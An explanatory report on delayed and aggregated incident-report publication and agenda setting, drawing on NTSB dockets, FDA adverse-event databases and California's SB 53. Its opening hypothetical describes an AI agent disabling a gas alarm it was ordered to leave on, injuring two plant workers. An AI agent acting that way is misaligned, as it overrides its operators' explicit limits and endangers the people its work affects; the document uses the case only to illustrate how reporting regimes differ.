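# Delayed and aggregated publication of incident reports: can they still set a political agenda?

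## What lies between confidential and public incident reporting?

Incident reporting means telling an authority about accidents, near misses and product failures so that people outside the firm concerned can learn from them. The authority can keep the reports confidential, so that the public cannot obtain them, or publish each one as it arrives. Some systems fall between these two. Under delayed publication, the authority releases the evidence on an incident after a waiting period or a triggering event, usually with the names still in it. Under aggregated publication, it releases counts or summaries covering many incidents and withholds the individual reports.

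Three American systems show the range between confidential and public reporting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens a public docket, a file of factual evidence on a single accident. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs public databases of reports that harm followed the use of a drug or device. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires an anonymized annual report on AI incidents starting January 1, 2027. All three raise the question of whether evidence that comes late or without names can push a problem up lawmakers' list, since lawmakers face far more problems than they can take up.

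### One incident, four regimes

In a hypothetical case, two workers at a town's water plant breathe chlorine gas on March 3 and spend a week in hospital. The local paper reports a leak. Some days later Halden, the company whose AI agent runs the plant's valves, reads the agent's logs and finds that the agent had switched off a gas alarm it had orders to leave alone. Halden reports this to the state regulator on March 10. The leak is public, but only Halden and the regulator know that the agent switched off the alarm.

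If reports are published immediately, the town reads about the alarm on March 11, when the two workers are barely home. The raw account names Halden and its product, and parts of it may turn out to be wrong.

Under a delayed file, the regulator confirms in March that it is looking into the leak and says little else. The following spring it makes the file public, including logs, interviews with the plant's operators, photographs, and emails between Halden and the town. The file gives the names and far more detail than Halden gave in March, but no finding of cause.

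With an open database, Halden's report appears unannounced after some weeks as one entry among thousands. The entry names the product and describes the incident in a paragraph, but includes nothing that would identify the workers. A reporter searching for Halden will find it, and so will a researcher counting disabled alarms across all suppliers, but neither can tell from the entry whether the agent caused the injuries.

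If the state publishes only an anonymous annual total, the town never learns about its own plant. The next January, the state publishes a count of nine incidents reported by developers, two of them with injuries. A resident who remembers the leak cannot tell whether it is one of those two.

Four choices produce these differences: when the release happens, whether names stay, how much detail survives, and who receives the information.

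| Regime | When | Names | Detail | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Within days | Firm and product | First account, unchecked | Officials and public almost together |
| Delayed file | After months or years | Usually kept | Logs, interviews, photographs | Investigators first, then everyone |
| Open database | After weeks or months | Product kept, victims removed | A short entry | Regulator first, then anyone who searches |
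| Anonymous annual total | Once a year | None | Counts or summaries | Regulator first, then everyone |

A designer can combine these to some extent. A regulator could publish reports within days but leave out the firm's name, or give a legislative committee the full reports and the public only a count. De-identifying a report means removing anything that would show which person or firm it concerns, which can include details as well as names. If only one company sells agents to water plants, for example, the words "water plant" identify it. Annual totals also add a delay, because a regulator can't count a year's incidents until the year ends.

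### Reasons to hold reports back, and reasons to release them

The usual case for confidentiality has four parts. People report more candidly when they do not expect public blame. Reports may contain trade secrets. They may describe a weakness that an attacker could use. A published admission may also be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

These reasons do not all support the same design. A security weakness stops being dangerous once it is fixed, so delaying publication is enough. Delay also helps protect trade secrets, which lose value with age, probably quickly in AI. It does less about blame and lawsuits, which depend on the firm being named, because a firm that knows it will be named next year has nearly as much reason to be guarded as one that will be named tomorrow. If candor is the main concern, removing names helps more than delaying publication.

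On the other side, publication lets people at risk protect themselves, lets firms learn from each other's failures, and lets outsiders check whether the regulator acts on the reports it receives. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Under a separate principle, they recommended adverse event reporting for AI so that government could monitor harms after a model's release and find gaps in existing regulatory powers. A regulator could do both without publishing the reports, so one can accept this case for collecting them and still favor secrecy.

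### Indicators, feedback and focusing events

Political scientists use "agenda" for the problems that officials are taking seriously at a given time. Much of the research on how problems reach the agenda starts from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which was based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) summarize the theory as three streams that run more or less independently: problems competing for attention, policies already on offer as solutions, and politics, meaning party control, interest groups and the national mood. When the three join, a window of opportunity opens and advocates can push their issue onto the agenda.

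Problems reach officials in three ways. Indicators are statistics that document a change, such as a rising death rate. Feedback is what officials learn from evaluating existing programs. Focusing events are crises and disasters that call attention to a problem. Kingdon also counted a powerful symbol that catches on and a policymaker's own experience as focusing events.

An annual total of AI incidents is an indicator, and so is a database once somebody counts its entries. The docket on a crash belongs to a focusing event, though attention to the crash may have faded by the time the docket is published. Any of the three could also serve as feedback if it contains evidence that an existing rule failed.

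Indicators usually need someone to promote them. Kingdon doubted that they were enough alone, writing that problems "need a little push" before officials and those who work with them take notice. Numbers have sometimes been enough, or nearly. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of the rise in opioid deaths that doctors began to report in the early 2000s. But the same chapter warns that officials often ignore statistical changes, and it quotes the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who argues that interest groups, agencies and policy entrepreneurs (people who invest effort in promoting a particular policy) use numbers to advance ideas they already prefer.

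Birkland also turned Kingdon's loose notion of a focusing event into something researchers could measure. Using natural disasters and industrial accidents, Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and that interest groups often fight afterwards to widen or contain the issue. The definition comes from Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster*, and DeLeo and colleagues quote it in full. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest, and the event is "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously". Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, restated the definition without the word "virtually". The original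 wording allows a delay of hours, perhaps a few days, but not a year.

With delayed publication, the regulator and the public no longer learn of an incident at the same time. In the invented case, the regulator learns about the alarm in March and the town learns about it the next spring. According to Birkland, advocates of change know they have little time and hurry to tie their proposal to the event, while opponents try to slow things down until public alarm has passed and the debate has turned to costs. A year's wait gives opponents the delay they want. Halden can use the year to prepare an answer or to fix the fault, in which case the file will describe a problem already solved.

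But "policy makers" includes more than the regulator. State legislators may know no more than their voters until the file opens, in which case both groups still learn of the incident at the same time, though late. Whether the release itself can count as a focusing event depends on the theory. Birkland reserves the term for unexpected events outside the main players' control, which excludes a release scheduled by a regulator. DeLeo and colleagues point out that punctuated equilibrium theory, a rival account in which long stability gives way to bursts of change, is broader and includes important court rulings. A dramatic release of documents might also qualify under that theory.

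Aggregation removes more of what defines a focusing event. A yearly count of nine incidents gives no places, dates or recognizable victims, so nothing appears sudden and no community can recognize itself as the one harmed. Birkland borrows a comparison of planes and cars from Kingdon. Flying is statistically safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people in one place at once, while car deaths are spread across time and place, so aviation is more prone to focusing events. A yearly total makes incidents look like car deaths even when one of them was more like a plane crash. The count still shows that harm occurred, and it keeps a kind of simultaneity if legislators and the public receive it on the same day.

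A published total can still serve as an indicator, and indicators can sometimes act like events. DeLeo and colleagues see no clear line between the two when numbers build up fast, as in the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which sickened and killed thousands of people within months. An annual count cannot build up this way and can at most jump from one edition to the next. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research that gives accumulation a larger role than the classic account does. According to this research, policy windows tend to open as experience with a problem mounts rather than after a single event. If that is right, a steady series of totals or a growing database has one advantage over a file on a single crash, because it can show the problem accumulating.

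### How fast attention fades

News coverage of a disaster or attack returns to normal after about ten days, according to *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (Lugos and Gruppi, 2026). The study collected 126,602 online articles from around the time of 12 American disasters and attacks between 2019 and 2025, starting a week before each event and ending 30 days after it. Coverage peaked on day 5, which accounted for about 8 percent of the articles on a disaster and 9 percent of those on an attack, against a normal level of 3 percent.

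They chose the events with the most deaths, but evidence from air crashes suggests that the result also holds for smaller events. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) tracked visits to Wikipedia articles on crashes and found that they fell quickly within about a week, whatever the death toll.

Some readers do stay. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, modeled Wikipedia visits after five kinds of event, aviation accidents among them, as the sum of two audiences:

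S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

Here S(t) is the number of daily visits t days after the peak, as a share of the peak. The first term describes people with a passing interest, and the second describes people with a lasting interest. C₁ and C₂ set the sizes of these two audiences, and β and α set how fast each one shrinks. For aviation accidents the median β was 0.45, so the passing audience shrinks by about 36 percent a day. The median α was 0.31, so the lasting audience on day 300 is still about a third of its size on day 10. The lasting audience becomes larger than the passing one 10 or 11 days after the peak. A file opened after a year would mostly reach this small, lasting audience.

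Coverage of a story can also come back. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) identified 98 "media storms", stories that many outlets covered heavily for at least a week, in 21 months of American online news. The storms lasted 15 days on average. Thirteen peaked on day 15 or later, and eight of those involved a foreseeable event, such as a court case, an election or a bill in Congress. Coverage of the trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who killed George Floyd, peaked 48 days after the story broke, on the day of the verdict. This is only slightly encouraging for scheduled releases, because only eight of the 98 storms fit this pattern, and a trial ends in a verdict, while a file of evidence without a finding of cause has no comparable conclusion.

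New accidents also renew attention to old ones, so an old report may find readers after the next crash. *Memory Remains* (2016), a second study by García-Gavilanes and other co-authors, found that the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 raised visits for several days to the article on American Airlines Flight 587, a much older crash, although neither article linked to the other. Kingdon had noticed something similar among officials. Every mention of aviation accidents in his interviews came in 1979, after a midair collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the following year.

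An incident can still affect politics after the ten days have passed. DeLeo and colleagues do tie the window for policy change to the period when press and public are watching the disaster and the recovery. But Birkland looks for effects on the agenda over two years, and adds that some come and go quickly while others take much longer. Evidence that arrives after twelve months may therefore still influence the legislature, even though it has missed the news cycle.

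### What would count as setting an agenda

A release sets the political agenda if it causes hearings, bills, orders or rules that would not otherwise have come when they did. The evidence for this normally begins with coverage that draws on the released material, and with a journalist, researcher, lawyer or campaign group that turns the material into a public claim. It has to end with an official act that someone can trace back to the release, such as a bill whose sponsor cites the file, a hearing where a witness reads from it, or a rule that relies on a figure available nowhere else.

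News coverage counts as agenda setting only if an official act follows. A hearing is such an act, even if no law results, because an issue can reach the agenda without changing policy. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings capture the agenda but do not often lead to policy change. Scientists or engineers may also analyze the released data, publish findings and perhaps redesign a product. If no official act follows, this is research use rather than agenda setting, even though it may prevent more injuries than a hearing would.

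A policy change that follows an event was not necessarily caused by it. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that civilian nuclear power in the United States was for practical purposes dead by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people believe caused the industry's collapse. The USA Patriot Act is a harder case. Congress passed it within weeks of the September 11 attacks, but the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The attacks very probably determined when it passed, which is enough to meet a test that asks whether an act came sooner than it otherwise would have. The Exxon Valdez oil spill meets that test more clearly. According to DeLeo and colleagues, it broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

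Delayed and aggregated releases can also be wrongly credited with changes, because the regulator reads the reports long before the public does. If the state orders Halden in June to put its alarms beyond the agent's reach and publishes the report the next spring, the order resulted from the confidential report, not its publication.

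## How does the NTSB release crash evidence, and what follows?

The NTSB is a good test of delayed publication because it publishes its evidence late but in great detail, and names the firms involved. It investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 60 accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. It cannot write rules or fine anyone, but it publishes its findings and recommends what others should do. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because it might have to criticize the department.

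### From the crash site to the final report

The NTSB releases the first information quickly. After a major accident it sends a "go-team" of specialists, often with one of its five board members as spokesperson, and tries to brief the press daily while the team is on the scene. The briefers give facts but decline to interpret them. According to NTSB's *Media Resources*, a preliminary report follows about a month later, also without a finding of cause. The public therefore knows about the accident during the delay but has to wait for the detail.

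Meanwhile, the firms involved help to investigate. Under its party system, the NTSB appoints organizations with technical knowledge as parties to the investigation, typically the operator, manufacturers, unions and emergency services. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, is by law a party to every aviation case. Party representatives join working groups under NTSB investigators, and each group collects facts on one subject, such as weather or maintenance. Only the NTSB analyzes the facts and determines the cause.

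In return, the parties agree not to discuss the investigation in public. Under the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, for example, an airline may say when the aircraft last had a major inspection, but not that it had no relevant maintenance problems, because that is a judgment for the NTSB. A party that releases investigative information without permission risks removal from the investigation.

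This gives firms a long head start on everyone else. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a group examined Uber's operations. The NTSB's factual report lists only two members, an NTSB investigator as chairman and Uber's head of system safety. Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By* cites a 2000 study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research group, which found that the party system works well enough in most cases but that conflicts of interest could compromise an investigation, or appear to.

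The silence rule probably affects the politics too. It stops a firm from spreading its own version of the accident, but it also prevents public disputes between airline and manufacturer that might have kept the story in the news. The rule covers only information about the accident, so a firm can still lobby on a pending bill.

Once investigators have gathered the facts, the NTSB opens the public docket. Sometimes it also holds an investigative hearing with sworn witnesses, in which case it releases the factual reports on the hearing's first day. Toward the end of the investigation, the parties may submit proposed findings, which the NTSB adds to the docket. Finally, the board members vote on a report with a probable cause and recommendations, usually one to two years after the accident. The NTSB can also issue recommendations, including urgent ones, at any point in the investigation.

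### What the docket holds and what it leaves out

A docket on a major accident contains the working groups' factual reports, interview transcripts, laboratory results, maintenance records and photographs, but no analysis by the NTSB. The NTSB warns readers not to draw conclusions from the docket about how or why the crash happened.

The NTSB may not publish cockpit audio, but the U.S. Code requires it to publish the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant. It must do so at its public hearing or, if it doesn't hold one, when it places a majority of the other factual reports in the docket. The same timing applies to recordings from trains, trucks and other surface vehicles. The Board may refer to any of these recordings earlier in a safety recommendation, so an urgent warning does not have to wait for the docket.

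The same law lets the NTSB give trade secrets to a congressional committee that has jurisdiction and requests them. It can release them to the public only to protect health and safety, normally after the owner has had a chance to comment. A committee can therefore see material that never appears in the public docket. For foreign accidents, the NTSB holds its records until the investigating country issues a final report or two years after the crash, whichever comes first, unless that country agrees to an earlier release.

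Congress also tried to keep the NTSB's conclusions out of suits for damages over an accident, and another section of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a Board report in them. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* distinguish the Board's report, which includes the probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports, and the NTSB does not object to the use of the factual reports in court. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a court struck out a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, despite the argument that facts from an investigation were admissible.

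The docket is more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer than the final report because the factual reports make up its core. The bar on using the final report in civil suits therefore reassures a firm that fears lawsuits only to a limited extent.

### When the docket opens

Two rules in the Code of Federal Regulations seem to conflict on when the NTSB creates an investigation's docket. Under *Records from accident investigations*, the NTSB compiles the docket "upon completion" of the investigation, while under *Public docket*, it sets up the docket after the accident and adds material as it becomes available.

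In major cases, the NTSB's practice falls between the two rules. It collects material from the start but releases nothing from the docket until it has finished gathering facts. It then opens the docket to the public while the analysis continues, and can add material later. This practice is consistent with the first rule if "completion" means completion of the fact-gathering, and with the second if "set up" does not mean "open to the public". Neither rule sets a deadline.

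The NTSB can take more than a year to release crash evidence. On November 12, 2022, a B-17 bomber and a P-63 fighter collided at the Wings Over Dallas airshow, killing six people. The NTSB opened the docket, with more than 1,900 pages, 485 days later, on March 11, 2024, before it had issued its final report (NTSB, 2024). If the curve that Igarashi and colleagues fitted to Wikipedia visits after aviation accidents holds here, the passing audience had vanished long before the docket opened, and the lasting audience had shrunk to about 30 percent of its size on day 10.

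The lag varies from case to case. The NTSB (2023) opened the docket just under a year after a seaplane crash killed ten people in Mutiny Bay, Washington. It had already issued urgent safety recommendations by then.

| Accident | Date | Docket opened | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision near Reagan National | January 29, 2025 | July 30, 2025 | 6 months |
| Mutiny Bay seaplane crash | September 4, 2022 | September 1, 2023 | 12 months |
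| Dallas airshow collision | November 12, 2022 | March 11, 2024 | 16 months |
| Tempe test-car crash | March 18, 2018 | November 5, 2019 | Almost 20 months |

The hearing explains the short wait in the Reagan National case, since the factual reports have to be ready when it begins.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The police chief first called the crash unavoidable. Police then released video showing the safety driver looking down, away from the road. According to Colorado Public Radio's *Arizona Suspends Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Testing After Fatal Crash* (2018), Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash and cited the video in a letter to the company. Ducey acknowledged that federal investigations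 were under way but said Arizona "must take action now".

On May 23 Uber said it would close its Arizona program, and it dismissed 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*). The NTSB published its preliminary report the next day. So the strongest official response to the crash was prompted by a short piece of raw evidence that the local police released at once, and Uber had announced it was leaving the state before the NTSB published anything of substance.

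The docket opened on November 5, 2019, with more than 400 pages. The preliminary report had already disclosed that the car detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, classified her as several different things, and did not brake because Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. The docket explained why the system failed, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* details. The software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. For about five seconds it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier path, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's lane. When it detected the danger about a second before impact, a feature meant to prevent braking at false alarms delayed braking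 for one second.

The docket also showed that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one in October 2017. Its self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents, most of them minor, in the previous 18 months. Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving cars had met only twice, and the state had collected no safety information from the companies.

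Reporters used this material immediately. Shepardson (2019), in *Uber test vehicles involved in 37 crashes before fatal self-driving incident*, led with the earlier crashes. The Associated Press' *Report on Uber Crash Questions Testing of Self-Driving Cars* (2019) led with whether the car should have been on public roads. It quoted a Princeton engineer who said such cars should stay on test tracks, a law professor who wanted companies to explain their safety case before testing, and Consumer Reports, which called for mandatory standards. Within days of the docket's release, nearly 20 months after the crash, academics and a campaign group were using its contents to make public demands, and journalists were reporting them. Fading attention did not prevent this, perhaps because this was the first pedestrian death of its kind and people were still arguing about the technology.

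Two weeks later, the Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a cell phone. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* also lists Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Readers of the docket coverage could easily have taken the software to be the main cause. The NTSB tells readers not to draw conclusions from a docket because of this risk.

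On November 20, 2019, the day after the Board's vote, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019) included passages on Tempe that were marked in the draft as subject to change until the Board had voted. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, senators at the hearing pointed out that only 17 of nearly 80 developers testing on public roads had filed a voluntary safety assessment with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to make those assessments mandatory and to evaluate them.

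The evidence thus reached a hearing, which counts as reaching the agenda, but it went no further at NHTSA. In a letter of March 6, 2020, NHTSA (2020) replied that it "does not believe that requiring reports would be appropriate at this time". It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure would achieve transparency fastest. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which is different from assessing a system before it goes on the road. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary oversight program in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), but it has since withdrawn the proposal.

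The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would make companies prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Center for Auto Safety objected that the bill would not require companies to submit these cases to NHTSA routinely. More than eight years after Herzberg's death, there is still no federal requirement of the kind the NTSB asked for.

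It is hard to credit the docket with much of this. The suspension in Arizona resulted from the crash and the police video. The Senate testimony came a day after the final report and two weeks after the docket, and it focused on the Board's recommendations. The docket clearly did inform the press and give critics of the industry specific facts, such as the missing safety plan. The argument about regulation was well informed as a result, but the critics mostly lost it in Washington.

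### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport within days, so officials first acted before any report came out, as they had in Tempe.

This time, though, the NTSB also acted early, publishing its preliminary report and urgent recommendations on March 11, about six weeks after the crash. It had found that a helicopter flying at the maximum permitted height on the route along the Potomac could pass as little as 75 feet below a plane landing on one of the airport's runways. It asked the FAA to close that stretch of the route whenever planes were using that runway, and to find an alternative for helicopters. The FAA closed the stretch within days. Later that month,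 senators at a hearing questioned the FAA's acting head about the NTSB's figures on earlier close encounters.

Those effects can be traced to the NTSB's preliminary report and urgent recommendations, which both come early in the process. The docket opened more than four months later.

The docket opened with a three-day investigative hearing that began on July 30, 2025. Senator Ted Cruz had introduced the main Senate bill, the ROTOR Act, on July 29. The bill mainly concerns ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions with a transmitter (ADS-B Out) and pilots see the aircraft around them with a receiver (ADS-B In). It would require the receiver and narrow an exemption that let military aircraft near Washington fly without transmitting. Because the bill came first, the docket cannot have caused it, although Cruz knew that the hearing was about to start and may have timed the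 announcement to it.

The evidence may have helped the bill advance afterwards. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025, but it fell one vote short in the House in February 2026, as California Insider (2026) reported. Leaders of the House committees had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called "watered down" in its first version. After revisions, the NTSB said the ALERT Act addressed the shortcomings its investigation had found, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), though the victims' families still wanted firmer deadlines. The House passed the ALERT Act on April 14 by 396 votes to 10.

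The final report visibly influenced this second bill. In January 2026 the Board had voted on its findings and 50 recommendations. A House Armed Services Committee summary of the ALERT Act matches provisions to the report's numbered recommendations. For example, it pairs Recommendation A-26-34 with a study of the altitude below which collision-avoidance systems stop giving alerts. The bill's sponsor, Representative Sam Graves, said it was "essential that we understood all the facts before legislating", according to Transportation Today's *House approves legislation addressing 2025 midair collision of Army Black Hawk helicopter*.

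Graves's remark may describe a committee that waited for evidence and then used it, or the committee may have used the unfinished investigation as a respectable excuse not to pass the stricter Senate bill. The revised ALERT Act satisfied the NTSB, which supports the first reading. The families' complaint about deadlines gives some support to the second.

The two chambers then had to reconcile their bills, and in late July 2026 the NTSB publicly pressed them to do so (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). On December 7 committee leaders announced an agreement under the ROTOR name. It would require aircraft in crowded airspace, including military aircraft, to carry equipment that helps pilots locate other aircraft, with an exception for high-security missions (ABC News, 2026, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*). The deadline for the alerting equipment is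 2031 (Blair, 2026, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash*). The agreement also requires safety reviews of air traffic around airports nationwide, audits of how the FAA oversees the military exemption, and a panel of experts to examine the FAA's safety management (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). Congress had yet to vote on it.

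The crash itself, not any document, put air safety on the agenda. Sixty-seven people died at an airport that members of Congress use, and the victims' families campaigned for almost two years. The NTSB's releases influenced how officials responded. The preliminary report led to the route closure, and the final report supplied much of the House bill. The docket's separate effect is the hardest to identify, because the NTSB released it at a hearing where witnesses testified about the same facts.

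The NTSB also did a good deal of its own lobbying. It lists advocacy for its recommendations as the last stage of its process, and Homendy testified at several hearings and criticized a bill by name. So unlike most published data, a docket is backed by an agency that will go to Congress and argue from the evidence, though the Tempe case shows that this is not always enough.

### Thirteen close encounters a day

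The most striking evidence in the Reagan National case was available before the crash. In its preliminary report the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That is about 13 a day, or 1.6 percent of the 944,179 commercial flights in that period. In 85 cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, which is about two a month, or one flight in 11,000.

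The NTSB used data the government already had, including flight records and reports that pilots and controllers had filed voluntarily. Since 2011, at least one airliner a month had received an automatic instruction to avoid a helicopter. Homendy said the FAA could have used this data at any time to see the trend.

Nobody acted partly because nobody had counted the encounters. To produce a count like 15,214, someone has to decide to look at helicopters and airliners near one airport and choose which distances matter. The NTSB knew what to look for after the collision, but until then the encounters were scattered among the records of many airports and many kinds of event. Each one had also ended safely, so pilots and controllers could take them as proof that the system worked. Witnesses at the July hearing described earlier concerns about the helicopter routes, but those concerns had gone to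 the FAA, which was responsible for the routes, and no outside body had been in a position to press the matter.

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress added five daily round trips at Reagan National Airport, over objections from Virginia and Maryland senators who argued that it was already too crowded. Legislators did not have the count of 13 close encounters a day during that debate, and the objecting senators would surely have used it.

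It is less clear that they would have won. Thirteen close encounters a day at one of the country's busiest airports might sound alarming to people outside aviation, but the FAA could have answered that one nautical mile is an ordinary distance in crowded airspace and that no one had been hurt. The 85 closest cases would have been harder to explain away. Closing one stretch of a helicopter route needed no act of Congress, and the FAA did it within days of the NTSB's request. An annual count of close encounters at each airport might have prompted the same order earlier by embarrassing the FAA, without the issue ever reaching the legislative agenda.

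### How often recommendations succeed

The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt somewhat more than 80 percent of its recommendations. This is impressive for an agency that cannot compel anyone, but it is a poor measure of agenda setting because a request that one company revise a manual counts the same as a request for a national rule. The figure also does not show how long adoption took.

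The recommendations from the Tempe crash fared worse. The NTSB made six, and its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists closing dates for only two, one addressed to Uber and one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators. The two addressed to NHTSA and the two addressed to Arizona have no closing date. A closing date does not necessarily mean that a recommendation succeeded, since the NTSB also closes recommendations that a recipient has rejected or that no longer apply.

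Federal agencies reject many NTSB recommendations because of cost. The Eno Center points out that these agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of a safety regulation, while the NTSB can recommend one without doing so. An agency may therefore fully accept the NTSB's account of a crash and still reject its recommendation.

Recommendations have one advantage over a docket, however damaging the docket's contents: they can require a reply. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to a recommendation addressed to the department. NHTSA's refusal after the Tempe crash came 86 days after the NTSB notified it.

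The adoption rate also doesn't show how much adoption depends on another accident happening. The NTSB had been asking for ADS-B In for well over a decade before the Reagan National collision. Senator Maria Cantwell, a lead sponsor of the ROTOR Act, called such alerting technology "long overdue" when she announced the December agreement. If Congress passes the bill, the recommendation will count as a success, even though it took a collision that killed 67 people to get it adopted.

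## What does the FDA's public database reveal, and who acts on it?

The FDA publishes millions of short reports and leaves most of the arguing from them to other people, whereas the NTSB publishes a long file on one accident and then uses it to argue before Congress. Each FDA report shows only that somebody suspected a product of causing harm, so anyone who wants to make a public claim has to find a pattern first.

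For decades the FDA kept these reports in separate databases. The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) covers drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material). The Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE) covers medical devices. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), covers vaccines. In 2026 the FDA began to merge all three.

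### From the patient to the public record

If a woman faints while taking a new arthritis drug, she or her doctor can report it to the FDA or the manufacturer, but neither has to. The manufacturer must forward any report it receives to the FDA. FAERS, the FDA's database of these reports, receives more than two million a year, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA starts publishing daily adverse event data*. The FDA warns users of its public dashboard that nobody has verified the reports, that many are duplicates or incomplete, and that an underlying disease or another drug may have caused the event.

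Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their product may have contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. The device reports therefore include near misses. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries at least to the manufacturer. If a hospital, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, MAUDE holds three records of it.

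Before publishing a device report, the FDA deletes trade secrets, confidential business information and private medical details. It also deletes the identities of the person who reported the event and the hospital where it happened, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. The published report still includes the brand, the manufacturer, the type of event and the outcome for the patient. As with pollution data that names firms, readers can compare different companies' products. But nobody outside the FDA can tell whether forty reports came from forty hospitals or from one hospital that kept misusing the device.

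The FDA's public device reports include a narrative, a written account of what happened, often with the manufacturer's comments. Its public drug reports have only coded fields, such as the drug, the patient's age and sex, and standard terms for the event. Anyone who wants the narrative of a drug report has to request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Kaylor reports in *FDA begins publishing daily adverse drug reports for drugs, biologics* that experts regard the lack of public narratives as the drug database's main limitation.

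The likely reason is privacy. An account of an illness can identify a patient even without a name, so someone has to read it and remove the revealing details. But privacy can't be the whole explanation, because the FDA already does this for about two million device reports a year. The new merged system includes AI tools for redaction, which could make it practical to publish drug narratives too. That would matter for politics as well as research, because few legislators would remember the woman at the wheel from a coded entry that might read "syncope" and "road traffic accident".

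### Quarterly, monthly, daily

The FDA published FAERS reports once a quarter until August 22, 2025, when it began publishing them daily. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said people "should not have to wait months" for the information. The change did not cover vaccines or devices.

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA said it had been processing about six million reports a year across seven databases, at a cost of $37 million a year. AEMS took over the FAERS reports at once and began to display those from VAERS. VAERS still has its own website and reporting rules, as the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* points out, so AEMS is a second place to read the same vaccine reports. Some headlines overstated the change, such as CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database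 to replace VAERS*.

The FDA promised to add device reports by the end of May 2026 and missed that date. In late July its data page still described the move as upcoming, and MAUDE was still running, with monthly updates. Once device reports move, readers should be able to search back to 1986 instead of only the last ten years, and to draw charts on the site, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises manufacturers. The firm warned its clients that consumers, advocacy groups and plaintiffs' lawyers may now run their own analyses.

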